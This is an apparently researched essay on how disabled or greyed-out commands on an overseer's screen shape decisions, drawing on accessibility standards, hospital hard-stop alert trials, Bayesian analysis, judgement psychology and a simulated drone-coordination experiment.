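Hiding unavailable commands is reasonable in office software, but an overseer may need to know about actions they can't take themselves. A coordinator who lacks the authority to land in a park should still know that a supervisor could order it. Hiding commands also moves the remaining buttons, whereas a fixed layout lets an experienced coordinator find a command by its position.

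*Disabled Irrelevant Things*, an older design pattern, instead argues for disabling actions because people feel more secure exploring software when they can trust it to block invalid actions. That trust is also dangerous for an overseer, because someone who trusts the filter completely has no reason to question an action left enabled.

Little evidence supports any of this guidance. Nielsen used two AI research tools to search about 60 sources and found no credible user data on which design works best. He still recommends a muted colour with an explanation, partly because one designer reported that users did better with muted buttons in tests. In an online discussion of that designer's post, 60% of respondents preferred a button that looks normal and shows an explanation of the problem after a click. This can work well for a long form, where the message can point to the missing field. With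 the same design, a drone coordinator might spend several seconds planning a landing before clicking and learning that it is unavailable.

### Contrast, keyboards and screen readers

Some overseers cannot easily read a greyed-out button. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes the main accessibility standards for the web, requires ordinary text to have a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 with its background. HTML5 Accessibility's *disabled and obscured* points out that the label of a disabled button is exempt, so it does not have to be legible. W3C's *Understanding SC 1.4.11 Non-text Contrast (Level AA)* sets a minimum ratio of 3 to 1 for the visual information that identifies a control, but also exempts inactive controls.

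W3C acknowledges that making inactive controls easier to see would help some people, but it could not find a solution that suits every case. Campbell (2018) explained on a W3C mailing list that faded controls were already very common and there was no consensus on an alternative. A screen can therefore meet W3C's standard even if an overseer with poor eyesight cannot tell which command the software has disabled. A designer can avoid this by keeping the label at full contrast and marking the disabled state with an icon or a crossed-out border.

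Web browsers by default skip disabled controls when someone moves through a page with the Tab key. People who rely on the keyboard will therefore never see an explanation that appears only when a mouse pointer rests on the disabled button. Touchscreens have no mouse pointer, so Nielsen suggests showing the explanation when the user taps the button.

Screen readers, which read a screen's contents aloud, may announce a disabled button as "dimmed" or "unavailable" without giving a reason. They can sometimes reach controls that the Tab key skips, as one participant noted of Apple's VoiceOver in a 2014 discussion titled *Best practice for aria-disabled and keyboard focus management*. Another participant saw the benefit of skipping disabled buttons but wanted people to be able to reach disabled menu items, because it is often useful to know what is unavailable there.

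An overseer's action set is more like a menu than a form, so disabled commands should stay reachable by keyboard but not selectable, with the reason shown beside them as ordinary text. The overseer may then need a few extra keystrokes to reach an available command, which a direct shortcut for each command could avoid.

### A trial of a nearly hard stop

Hospitals have tested blocking actions more thoroughly than most other workplaces. Doctors order drugs through software that can interrupt a dangerous order, and researchers can count what the doctors do next. *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) defines a hard stop as an alert that either prevents an action or requires a third party to override it. A soft stop lets users proceed once they have entered a reason. A passive alert only displays information.

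The best-known trial concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. In *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe how they and their colleagues randomly assigned nearly 2,000 resident physicians and nurse practitioners at two Philadelphia hospitals to two groups. In the control group, a pharmacist phoned clinicians who ordered both drugs, as was already the practice. In the intervention group, a pop-up window blocked the order.

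Penn Medicine, the health system that ran the trial, called this a "nearly hard stop" because clinicians could get past it, but only in deliberately inconvenient ways. They could phone the pharmacist or enter in the window that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. They used the second option for only seven alerts.

The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts in the intervention group (57.2%) and in 20 of 148 cases in the control group (13.5%), where the software only recorded when an alert would have fired. Strom and Schinnar write that the intervention group was 88% less likely to reorder, but that figure comes from an odds ratio of 0.12 and overstates the effect. Clinicians reordered the drug in 86.5% of control cases and 42.8% of intervention cases, a reduction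 of about half, which is still very large for an alert.

The effect was strongest in the first three months and then steadily declined, although the groups still differed at the end. Only 55 clinicians triggered the 194 alerts, and only 45 accounted for the 148 control cases.

The trial began in August 2006 and was meant to last seven months, but the university's ethics board stopped it after about six because four patients in the intervention group had treatment delayed or missed. One received the antibiotic three days late, and another, who was critically ill, did not receive it as a preventive treatment. The other two received warfarin one day and three days late. Their records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the four were about one in 13 of the 52 patients the alerts had concerned. The board had initially questioned whether the trial was ethical because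 it seemed obvious that the alert would work and that the control group would miss the benefit.

The trial's main measure could not reveal this problem, because a clinician who gave up on a drug the patient needed counted as a success, just like one who avoided a dangerous combination. Strom and Schinnar also say it is unclear whether the benefits outweighed the harms, because nobody had reviewed how many patients who received both drugs went on to bleed. A designer who tests a greyed-out "land here" button by measuring how rarely people land would make the same mistake as the trial.

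The wording of the alert may have contributed to the delays. It said the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic, and told clinicians who urgently needed to add the antibiotic to contact the pharmacy. It told those who wanted to add warfarin only that the order would go through if they stopped the antibiotic. It didn't explain how to order warfarin for a patient who needed to stay on the antibiotic. Two of the four delays involved warfarin, though the trial was not designed to show why the delays happened.

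After the trial, the hospitals went back to relying on a pharmacist's call. About 300 of their patients a year still received both drugs, according to Penn Medicine, and this was warranted for some, such as those with HIV. Strom said in HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good* that hard alerts should be used "extremely judiciously". His example of a suitable use was to block a prescription of isotretinoin, which can cause birth defects, for a pregnant woman.

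### Later reviews and workarounds

Powers and colleagues reviewed 32 studies of hard stops. Four compared them with soft stops, and hard stops worked better in three, according to TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*. None of the studies compared how often patients came to harm under the two designs, so there is much better evidence that hard stops change behaviour than that they are safer.

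People also find ways around a block. In one of the reviewed studies, a note template required clinicians to state the purpose of a chemotherapy treatment before they could finish the note. They avoided the template, and the number of stated purposes did not rise. In another, the researchers suspected that users were entering false values to stay below the alert threshold. Entering false values is worse than openly overriding an alert, because other software may use the wrong data in the record. Acceptance was higher where hospitals had involved users, revised the alerts several times and responded quickly to complaints.

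A larger and more recent review, *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025), covers prescribing alerts in general. Prescribing improved in 58 of its 69 studies, including 8 of the 13 randomised trials and 50 of the 56 other studies. Most of the others compared the periods before and after a hospital introduced an alert. Studies with weaker designs reported benefits more often, and most of the 69 failed the review's quality criteria. Only 11 reported on patients' outcomes. The review counts the warfarin trial among the successes for prescribing and notes its treatment delays separately.

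Doctors seem to override alerts much less often when doing so takes more effort. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* describes a hospital where doctors had to phone the laboratory to repeat any of more than 1,200 tests. They overrode only 3% of these alerts, compared with 97% of allergy alerts, most of which required only a reason. The phone call does not explain the whole gap, because duplicate tests and possible allergies involve different decisions. The hospital estimated that it avoided $183,586 in costs over two years, but this excluded doctors' time on the phone.

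The timing of an alert can also affect how people respond. *Impact of a “Chart Closure” Hard Stop Alert on Prescribing* tested an alert that stayed passive during a patient's visit and forced a response only when the doctor closed the record. Doctors responded to 22% of overlooked treatment opportunities, up from 11%, but some may have noticed the alert only after the patient had left. In *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools*, people could postpone an alert, but this saved no time compared with completing it, partly because the alert kept coming back.

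Abu Esba and colleagues designed a hard stop for a much narrower set of cases, after a Saudi hospital system found that a prescriber, a pharmacist and a nurse had all bypassed the same allergy alert before a patient was harmed. It blocks an order only if the patient has had a severe reaction to exactly the same drug. The prescriber can then cancel the order or send it to a second prescriber, who approves or rejects it. If the second prescriber approves it, the software also orders an emergency kit for allergic shock. The team left out related drugs because blocking them would have caused many unnecessary interruptions and pushed doctors towards worse alternatives. It planned to monitor the hard stop for two years, including by checking whether cancelled orders should have gone ahead.

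### What an override must show when time is short

Hospital overrides usually take minutes, while participants in the drone task had seven seconds to act. The lessons for a coordinator's screen are therefore extrapolations, but some do not depend on the exact time limit.

The override has to be visible next to every blocked command it applies to. The warfarin message shows how easily a designer can provide an exception for one order and forget the reverse case. If the coordinator needs someone else's approval, the screen should also show who will answer, how long that usually takes and what the drone will do in the meantime. Approval is useless if it arrives after the drone's battery runs out. When there is no time to ask anyone, the coordinator should be able to act alone and explain the decision later. Requiring a typed explanation first would take time away from the decision and encourage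 people to type anything that enables the button.

The explanation for a blocked action should include the evidence and its age, such as "object detected by the lower camera, 4 seconds ago", with the camera's picture beside it. The coordinator can then check that specific claim instead of deciding whether to trust the software in general.

The screen also has to name the exact action that the override will release. *Limit Use of ADC Overrides to Keep Patients Safe* (Taylor, 2023) reports that in 2017 a US nurse used a drug cabinet's override function, typed "VE" to get the sedative Versed, and gave the patient the wrong drug. Such cabinets can require more letters before they show a match. American Nurse's *Successful implementation of a five-character override in automatic dispensing cabinets* describes a hospital team that raised the minimum from one to five and tested whether this would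 slow nurses down. On a drone screen, a button labelled "land here despite object" would be safer than one labelled "override", because the coordinator would be less likely to release the wrong command.

Mistakes with overrides are often harmless. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority analysed 583 reported events involving overrides from 2013 and 2014. More than 75% reached the patient, but only two caused harm. However, reports miss errors nobody notices, and a drone landing on a child's bicycle may be harder to recover from. As with the emergency kit in the Saudi system, the software could prepare for a bad outcome by descending slowly and keeping a large "climb" button available until the drone lands.

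Finally, the coordinator must see whether the override worked and when it ends. Herrmann wants it to be clear to users when the automation has resumed, so that they cannot forget to switch back. An override of "land here" should apply to one landing. If the button stayed enabled afterwards, the coordinator on the next shift might assume that the software had found the lawn clear.

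## What a greyed-out option implies about the others

Greying out "land here" can change what a coordinator should believe about "fly back" and "hold position", even though those buttons look the same. If one of the commands must be right and "land here" is now less likely to be, at least one of the others is more likely to be right. How much more likely depends on how the software chooses which commands to grey out.

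### How one disabled action changes the odds of the rest

Before looking at the buttons, the coordinator has some idea of how likely each command is to resolve the situation. The pattern of open and greyed-out buttons is evidence, like a wind reading, and Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine it with those earlier beliefs. For each command, the coordinator estimates how likely this exact pattern would be if that command were the right one, then multiplies that by the command's earlier probability. The coordinator then scales the results to add up to 100%, so a change in one command's probability always changes at least one other's.

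The pattern of greyed-out commands is evidence about which command is right only if that pattern is more likely when some commands are right than when others are. If restricted zones are equally common whether or not landing would solve the problem, a block for that reason doesn't change how likely landing is to be the solution. A block because of an object on the lawn makes landing less likely to be the solution, because objects are more common where landing would be a mistake. If the button is grey and no reason is shown, the coordinator doesn't know whether to revise any beliefs.

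### An illustration with six actions

In this example with invented numbers, a drone has six possible commands, exactly one of which is right. The coordinator gives "fly back" a 40% chance of being the right one, "hold position" 30%, "try another spot" 12%, "climb" 8%, "land here" 6% and "lower the package" 4%. A filter greys out four commands and leaves two open. The right command is one of the open two nine times in ten. The selection is otherwise random.

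Suppose the two favourites, "fly back" and "hold position", stay open. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. If "fly back" is right, the filter leaves it open with a probability of 0.9 and picks "hold position" as the other open command with a probability of one in five. The chance of this pattern is 0.9 × 1/5 = 0.18. It is the same if "hold position" is right.
2. If one of the other four is right, the filter has made a mistake, which has a probability of 0.1. It has then picked this pair from the ten possible pairs of wrong commands. The chance of this pattern is 0.1 × 1/10 = 0.01.
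3. Multiplying by the earlier chances gives 0.40 × 0.18 = 0.072 for "fly back", 0.30 × 0.18 = 0.054 for "hold position" and 0.30 × 0.01 = 0.003 for the other four together.
4. These add up to 0.129, so the chance that a greyed-out command was right is 0.003 / 0.129, or about 2%. It was 30% before.

Now suppose only the two weakest commands stay open. The open pair gets 0.10 × 0.18 = 0.018, and the four greyed-out commands get 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.009. The chance that the right command is greyed out is therefore 0.009 / 0.027, or one in three.

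| Command | Before | "Fly back" and "hold position" open | "Land here" and "lower the package" open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly back | 40% | 56% | 15% |
| Hold position | 30% | 42% | 11% |
| Try another spot | 12% | 0.9% | 4% |
| Climb | 8% | 0.6% | 3% |
| Land here | 6% | 0.5% | 40% |
| Lower the package | 4% | 0.3% | 27% |

The filter is equally reliable in both columns. It leaves out the right command in 10% of all cases, but much more often when the open commands look implausible. A coordinator who knows only the overall figure would trust the second screen too much, because even the best command on it, "land here", would be wrong 60% of the time.

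The error rate matters most when the open commands are surprising. The next table repeats the calculation for filters of different quality:

| How often the right command is open | Chance it is greyed out if the two favourites are open | Chance it is greyed out if the two weakest are open |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.2% | 4% |
| 90% | 2% | 33% |
| 70% | 8% | 66% |
| 33% | 30% | 90% |

In the last row, the chances are the same as before the coordinator saw the buttons. A filter that picks two of six commands blindly keeps the right one a third of the time, so its choice gives no information about which command is right.

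The 90% filter is still useful. Without it, a coordinator who always picks the favourite is right 40% of the time. With it, a coordinator who always picks the more plausible of the two open commands is right about 68% of the time, even though the filter blocks the right command in one case out of ten. An override would help recover some of those cases, and the coordinator can use the calculation to judge when to consider one.

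All of this assumes that the filter's mistakes are unrelated to the coordinator's impressions, which may be false in practice. If a frozen sensor shows calm air, the coordinator will find "hold position" plausible, and the software may leave it available for the same reason. Their agreement then adds little evidence, and the 2% is far too low. A surprising action set is easier to interpret if the software has used information that the coordinator lacks, such as a second camera. This is another reason to show the evidence behind a block.

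The example also treats the commands as independent, but real commands often fail for the same reason. If strong wind makes "land here" unsafe, it probably makes "land under shelter" less safe too. Greying out one would then be evidence that the other is less safe, even if it stays available.

### The same buttons under a different rule

Now suppose the filter always leaves the right command open. As the second option, it keeps the wrong command that the coordinator had thought most likely, instead of choosing one at random.

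Suppose that "fly back" and "try another spot" are open. "Fly back" was the favourite at 40%, and "try another spot" ranked third at 12%. It seems natural to choose "fly back", but this can't be right:

1. If "fly back" were right, the most tempting wrong command would be "hold position", so the open pair would be "fly back" and "hold position".
2. If "hold position" were right, it would be open, but it is greyed out. The same applies to the three weakest commands.
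3. If "try another spot" is right, the most tempting wrong command is "fly back", which gives exactly the pair on the screen.

"Try another spot" must therefore be right, so its probability has risen from 12% to 100%. A filter that never errs but picks the second command at random could leave the same pair open. The two commands would then keep their earlier ratio of 40 to 12, and "fly back" would have a 77% chance of being right. The coordinator should therefore press a different button depending on which filter is in use, even though both filters produce the same screen and have the same error rate.

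Under the second rule, the fact that "fly back" is open doesn't make it more likely to be right, because it is open in every case, either as the right command or as the most tempting wrong one. A coordinator who knows this rule can be right 70% of the time by identifying the right command with certainty in the 30% of cases where "hold position" is greyed out and choosing "fly back" in the rest. One who doesn't know the rule and always picks "fly back", the favourite, is right 40% of the time, the same as with no filter.

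The Monty Hall problem has the same structure. A contestant picks one of three doors, and a prize is behind one of them. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door that hides nothing and offers the contestant a switch. Suppose the contestant picked door 1 and the host opened door 3. If the prize is behind door 1, the host could have opened door 2 or door 3, so there was a 50% chance he would open door 3. If the prize is behind door 2, he had to open door 3. The prize is therefore twice as likely to be behind door 2 as door 1, so switching wins two times in three.

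The two closed doors are not equally likely to hide the prize, though many people insist they are. They would be if the host had opened one of the other two doors at random and happened to find nothing behind it. The contestant sees the same three doors either way, and only the host's rule differs. The contestant's own door resembles "fly back" in the example. The host was never going to open it, so its staying closed is no evidence that the prize is behind it.

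Kale (2025), in *Toward a Logic of Generalization about Visualization as a Decision Aid*, describes this problem for charts. A chart design maps possible states of the world to possible pictures, and the viewer tries to reverse the mapping to work out the state. The viewer then chooses the action with the best expected result, taking into account how good or bad each result would be. The paper doesn't discuss disabled buttons, but the account fits them well. Overseers can't reverse a mapping they don't know, so they need to know the filter's rule and its error rate.

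That is a lot to put on a button, and some of it belongs in training. A line above the commands could say "2 of 6 commands passed the safety check; in tests, the right one was missing in 10% of cases like this". The words "cases like this" matter because a filter can do well overall but badly in fog. A precise rule may be hard to state if the software computes its action sets from a learned model, but developers could still measure how often each command was right when it was available and when it was greyed out.

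Even with this information, few people would do the multiplication in seven seconds. Kale notes that viewers often interpret charts by rules of thumb. Psychologists have studied several such rules that might apply to greyed-out actions, but mostly using lists and menus with nothing greyed out.

### What people do with missing branches

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether people notice when branches are missing. Their diagram of why a car might fail to start had six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems".

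One group of students saw the full diagram. Two other groups saw versions with three of the named branches removed. The instructions warned everyone that the named categories probably didn't cover all possibilities. Participants then estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each category caused. The figures below are percentages, taken from a later account by the same researchers, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*:

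| Cause | Full diagram (93 people) | First short version (29 people) | Second short version (26 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | removed |
| Starting system | 19.5 | removed | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | removed | 34.3 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | removed |
| Mischief | 5.1 | removed | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
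| "Other" if people had fully allowed for the removed branches | 7.8 | 46.8 | 61.1 |

In the first short version, "all other problems" included the starting system, ignition and mischief. The probability people gave that category should have risen sixfold, to 46.8%, but it less than doubled. They gave most of the missing probability to the branches they could see. Their answers were very close to what they would have given if they had completely neglected the three removed branches and scaled up the rest. Complete neglect would have put "other" at 12.8% and the battery at 43.2%, which is exactly the group's figure for the battery. The second group did somewhat better, putting "other" at 22.7% when complete neglect would have put it at 16.7%.

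In a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. They therefore underestimated the overall chance of failure as well as the part of it left out of the diagram.

Expertise helps somewhat. The researchers repeated the test with car mechanics who had about 15 years of experience on average. Thirteen saw the full diagram and 16 saw the first short version. The second group put "other" at 21.5%, when it should have been 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues conclude that the mechanics were almost as insensitive as lay people. But the mechanics may have been more sensitive than that, because they moved about 41% of the missing probability to "other", compared with 16% for students who saw the same version. The groups were small, but a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject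 were more accurate and less biased, though they still didn't adjust completely.

Removing a command from a drone's screen is similar to removing a branch from the diagram. If only "land here" and "lower the package" were visible, a coordinator who forgot the other four commands would put "land here" at 60% instead of the correct 40%. Greying out the four commands should reduce this error because their names stay on the screen as a reminder, which is another reason to grey them out rather than hide them. But the mechanics and students had no reason to think that anyone had judged the missing branches unimportant. The coordinator may think this about a greyed-out command, and might then dismiss it even though it is still visible.

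### Support theory and the way a question divides the possibilities

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory in 1994 to explain results like these. Its central idea is that people judge descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description has a certain amount of support, which is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of A rather than B is the support for A divided by the support for both:

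P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Dividing a broad description into named parts tends to increase its total support, because the parts bring to mind reasons that the broad description doesn't. In their car study, Fischhoff and colleagues had already found that people thought a branch more important when it was presented as two separate branches.

The fault-tree table shows roughly how large the effect is. In the full diagram, the starting system, ignition, mischief and "other" together received 46.8%, compared with 53.3% for the battery, fuel and engine. In the first short version, the same possibilities appeared only as "all other problems" and received 14.0%, compared with 85.7%. By the formula, listing these possibilities separately gave them more than five times as much support relative to the battery, fuel and engine.

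A screen that lists four greyed-out commands by name should therefore leave the coordinator with more doubt about the available ones than a screen that shows only "4 other commands unavailable". The second screen is more compact and looks tidier. The doubt would be useful when the filter is often wrong but could slow the coordinator down when the filter is nearly always right.

People who know very little tend to start by giving each possibility the same chance, and the number of possibilities they consider depends on how the question divides them. Fox and Rottenstreich showed this in 2003 with two wordings of a question about the same event. "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" suggests two possibilities, yes and no, so people start from 50%. "Will the hottest day of the week be Sunday?" suggests seven, so they start from 14%.

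Ding and Feldman, in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated four of the original studies with 603 Americans. These were their averages:

| What people estimated | Wording that suggests two possibilities | Wording that suggests more |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day | 31.9% | 26.7% (7 days) |
| A weather event with an equal-chances value of 5 in 7 | 56.8% | 66.9% |
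| One of ten candidates gets a job | 59.9% | 47.5% |
| One of 30 shares rises most | 19.8% | 18.0% |

If the longer list simply made people give lower numbers, it would have lowered the estimate in the second row too. It raised that estimate instead, which the theory predicts because five possibilities in seven is a larger share than one in two. The wording made no reliable difference in the last row, and in a fifth question, about sport, only one of two statistical tests detected an effect.

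In a published summary of the peer review, *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing*, Espinosa (2025) reports that seven of the eleven effects were in the same direction as in 2003 but weaker, and one was consistent with the original. Ding and Feldman call the replication mostly successful, while FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in a database of replications, records it as mixed.

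For overseers, the most important result that failed to replicate concerns decisions. Participants chose between a certain $10 and a bet that paid $50 if a particular share rose more than the 29 others in an index. In the original study, 23% took the bet when the wording suggested two possibilities and 11% when it suggested 30. In the replication, 21.0% and 23.8% did, which was not a reliable difference. Wording can evidently change the probability people report without changing their decisions.

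Suppose a screen shows six commands, two open and four greyed out. A coordinator who knows nothing about the situation could divide the probability equally among all six, giving each about 17%, or between the two open ones, giving each 50%. If the filter leaves the correct command open 90% of the time, as in the illustration, the correct probabilities are 45% for each open command and 2.5% for each greyed-out one, so counting only the open ones is more accurate. If the software greys out commands for reasons unrelated to which one is right, such as flight restrictions, counting all six is better.

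### Grouping options on a menu

Disabling some options is one way to divide a menu. Tannenbaum, Fox and Goldstein, in *Partitioning Menus to Nudge Single-item Choice*, studied a milder way, in which all options remain available but some have their own line and others share one. Across seven experiments, people were on average 28 percentage points more likely to choose from a set of options when each had its own line.

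In one experiment, 299 people chose among six charities for a possible $10 donation. Half saw three animal charities listed individually and three environmental ones together on a fourth line, and the others saw the reverse. In the first group, 85% chose an animal charity, compared with 53% in the second. Participants had to write out their choice, so a charity on the shared line took no more effort to select.

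Another experiment comes closer to changing only the look of a button. In it, 199 people saw six gambles, each with a pie chart of its payoffs and probabilities. Only the borders around the charts differed between participants. When each of the three riskier gambles had its own border, 22% of participants picked one of them, compared with 7% when a single border enclosed all three. The borders had this effect even though everyone had full information about every option.

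One explanation is that people pay more attention to options with their own line. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested this with 201 people who chose among unpleasant chores. Extra attention to an unpleasant option usually makes people avoid it, so if attention explained the effect, listing chores individually should have made people choose them less often. Instead, 82% chose indoor chores when the menu listed them individually, compared with 44% when it grouped them.

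The researchers argue that people instead read the layout as a sign of what others choose. A menu designer would presumably give popular options their own line and group the unpopular ones together. In one experiment, 154 participants estimated that options would be 23 points more popular when the menu listed them separately. In another, with 302 people, some estimated each category's popularity before seeing the menu. The effect on choice was 29 points for them and 41 for people who saw the menu first. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.036), but most of the effect remained, so beliefs about popularity seem to be only part of the explanation.

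Most of these decisions were matters of taste, such as holidays and desserts, where following the crowd does little harm. It could be more serious for people with professional duties. Tannenbaum and colleagues also describe their earlier study of 84 practising primary care physicians around Chicago, who chose treatments for seven fictional patients with respiratory infections. Some menus listed over-the-counter medicines individually and grouped the prescription drugs, and others did the reverse. The physicians chose the more aggressive treatments less often when these were grouped on one line. The effect was smaller here, at about 11 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 20.1, so the true effect could be quite small. Nobody observed what the physicians prescribed to real patients.

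Some other research on grouping has failed to replicate. In an earlier study, people picked sweets from bowls and seemed to spread their choices across the bowls. Reichelson, Zax and colleagues (2018), in *Partition Dependence in Consumer Choice*, ran three experiments based on that study and found that the set-up didn't reliably produce the effect, although they don't dispute that grouping matters elsewhere. Ding and Feldman mention a later replication of the same research that succeeded. Picking several sweets also differs from pressing one button, because people who pick several may want variety.

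If people treat the division of a menu as advice, greying out should be stronger advice, because a grey button shows that the software has blocked an action, while a shared line only hints at what others prefer. Overseers may infer that the software has checked and approved the available actions. That is true of some filters, but others disable an action only when they detect a problem and leave it available when they have no data. A drone with an obstructed camera could show "land here" as available because its filter had detected no problem. A third appearance for "not checked" would prevent this misunderstanding.

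The experiment in which people first estimated popularity suggests another remedy. The software could show the readings, ask the coordinator which command seems best and only then grey out the commands it rejects. The coordinator would have their own belief to compare with the filter, and would notice when the open commands were surprising. This takes time, so it suits reviewing an order or a document better than handling a drone in trouble. It may also work less well for facts than for popularity, because a coordinator should often defer to software that has better information.

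The quality of the ranking also matters. In *Choice Architecture for Healthier Insurance Decisions*, Dellaert and Johnson studied menus that split health insurance plans into separate parts. When the best plans came first, the split helped people concentrate on them. When the best plans were further down, it discouraged people from searching and made them less likely to find a good one. An overseer's screen that shows a few commands and puts the rest behind a "more" button would likewise help if the best commands were among those shown and hinder if they were behind the button.

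The number of open options may influence whether people act at all. Medical Economics (2025) reports an experiment in which physicians decided whether to keep to an existing plan, such as refilling an opioid prescription, or switch to an alternative, such as a different painkiller. Physicians who saw two to four suitable alternatives were more likely to change the plan than those who saw one, and nearly twice as likely in the opioid case. This contradicts a well-known 1995 study, which suggested that extra alternatives make doctors keep their current plan. For a coordinator, the existing plan is whatever the drone does if nobody intervenes. A filter that leaves one command open might therefore make intervention less likely, even if that command is the right one. However, the alternatives in the experiment were all medically appropriate, and adding wrong commands to a screen could have a different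 effect.

### Phantom options and reactance

Every option on these menus was available. Psychologists use the term "phantom" for an option that people can see but can't have, such as a sold-out flight that still appears in search results. A greyed-out command fits this definition well.

A phantom, an option that is shown but can't be chosen, often makes the most similar available option more appealing, even when the phantom is slightly better than that option. A traveller who wanted the sold-out 9 o'clock flight may take the 10 o'clock one without looking closely at the train. A coordinator who wanted to land on the lawn and finds that command greyed out may choose "land on the driveway".

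When the lawn landing is greyed out, an overseer may be drawn to the driveway because it is similar, whatever the reason the lawn was rejected. That could be a mistake. If the software rejected the lawn because of wind, the driveway has the same problem, and the grey button should make both landings less plausible. If it rejected the lawn because of a garden chair, the driveway may be the best choice.

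Reactance could push people in a different direction. The psychologist Jack Brehm introduced the term in 1966 for the resistance people feel when something threatens their freedom to choose. They may want the forbidden option more or try to get it back. Tannenbaum and colleagues suggest that, similarly, people who distrust a menu's designer or see its layout as manipulation may choose against it to assert their independence. They didn't test this.

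Reactance concerns how much people want an action, which can differ from how likely they think it is to work. A coordinator might resent losing "land here" and look for an override while still believing that the software is probably right. But wanting an action can also lead people to look for reasons in its favour, which would make it seem more plausible. Experienced overseers may be more prone to this than beginners, since they trust their own judgement more and have more practice getting around software. An explanation that gives a specific cause for the block might reduce their resentment.

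These theories make conflicting predictions about a greyed-out command. People might neglect it, as they neglected the missing branches of the fault tree, or treat it as something the software has rejected. They might also want it more, or turn to whatever resembles it. None of the experiments described here measured how likely people thought a greyed-out action was to resolve a situation, so applying their results to an overseer's screen is an inference.

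Researchers could test this by showing participants the same situation with a command available, greyed out or missing, and asking them to rate every command. If they also varied the filter's stated error rate, they could see whether the ratings change as Bayes' rule requires. They would need to record choices as well as ratings, because the wording in Ding and Feldman's replication changed people's estimates but not their bets. An experiment that greyed out actions in a simulated drone task provides more direct evidence.

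## The drone experiment on greyed-out actions

Researchers at Saarland University and the University of Freiburg greyed out actions in the simulated drone task. Participants watch a flight, then have seven seconds to choose one of six actions. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) describes how the greying out affected people's decisions and their feelings about the work. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) reports how responsible the same participants felt when a drone crashed.

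### One, two, four or six open actions

The researchers recruited 280 people online and analysed data from 274 of them. Each person had one, two, four or six available actions in every round. The other actions stayed on the screen in grey, but participants could not select them. Those with only one available action could select it or let the time run out.

The experiment used ten emergencies based on the scenarios of Gundappa and colleagues. In the first nine, exactly one action would save the drone, and the researchers always left that action available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that everyone would experience at least one.

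In the groups with two and four open actions, the researchers left open the wrong actions that people in the earlier study had chosen most often.

All four groups saw the same videos, and the same readings lit up during the ten seconds before the choice. After choosing, participants wrote down what information they had considered, why the other actions were less suitable and whether they would select any of them. They then learned whether the drone had survived and, if it had crashed, why. After rounds 1, 5, 9 and 10, they rated their autonomy, motivation, workload and how meaningful the work was on seven-point scales.

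The researchers recorded what people chose when some actions were greyed out, but did not ask them to rate how likely each action was to work. Participants' written answers may hint at how plausible they found the greyed-out actions, but the researchers used these answers mainly to check that participants were engaged and had reasons for their choices.

### Accuracy and speed

People with one open action made better decisions than each of the other groups (p < 0.001 in all three comparisons). This was almost inevitable, because in the first nine rounds they could fail only by not pressing the button. Pairwise tests found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups with two, four and six open actions. In *AI Support in Safety-Critical Tasks*, a later, peer-reviewed version of the first paper, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) describe it as surprising that only restricting people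 to a single action improved performance.

It is surprising because greying out four wrong actions makes guessing much easier. Someone who picks blindly is right 17% of the time with six open actions, 25% with four and 50% with two. The statistical models of Faas and colleagues make it possible to compare these figures with people's actual accuracy. The percentages below are approximate, calculated from the models' coefficients for a person with average ratings:

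| Open actions | Blind guessing | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 50% | 48% | 70% | 62% |
| Four | 25% | 46% | 57% | 60% |
| Six | 17% | 33% | 50% | 61% |

The names of the variables suggest that the figures for rounds 5 and 9 also average some earlier rounds.

In round 1, people with two open actions did no better than chance, while people with six were right about twice as often as chance would predict. The group with six was still about 15 percentage points less accurate than the group with two, a significant difference that had disappeared by round 9.

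The models therefore complicate the claim that two, four and six open actions were equally good. The pairwise tests used each person's average over nine rounds and corrected for six comparisons, so they could easily miss a modest difference that existed only at the start. The researchers also chose the sample size to detect medium-sized effects, and they noticed that accuracy tended to fall as the number of open actions rose. Greying out four actions may well have helped beginners until everyone learned from the feedback and the benefit faded. If all participants saw the emergencies in the same order, some of the change between rounds could be due to differences in difficulty, but that would not explain why the gap between the groups closed.

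Having only one open action also saved time. In round 1, all groups took between 3.9 and 4.5 seconds to decide. By round 9, people with one open action took 2.9 seconds and the others about 3.5. Almost three seconds is still a long time to press the only available button, so some people may have been checking whether the action made sense.

### Why two open actions helped so little

One explanation is that the grey buttons removed mistakes that few people would have made anyway. Suppose that 60 of 100 people with six open actions choose correctly, 35 choose the same tempting wrong action, and 5 choose one of the other four. Greying out those four can help at most 5 people. The other 35 can still choose the action they wanted, and seeing it left open may even reassure them.

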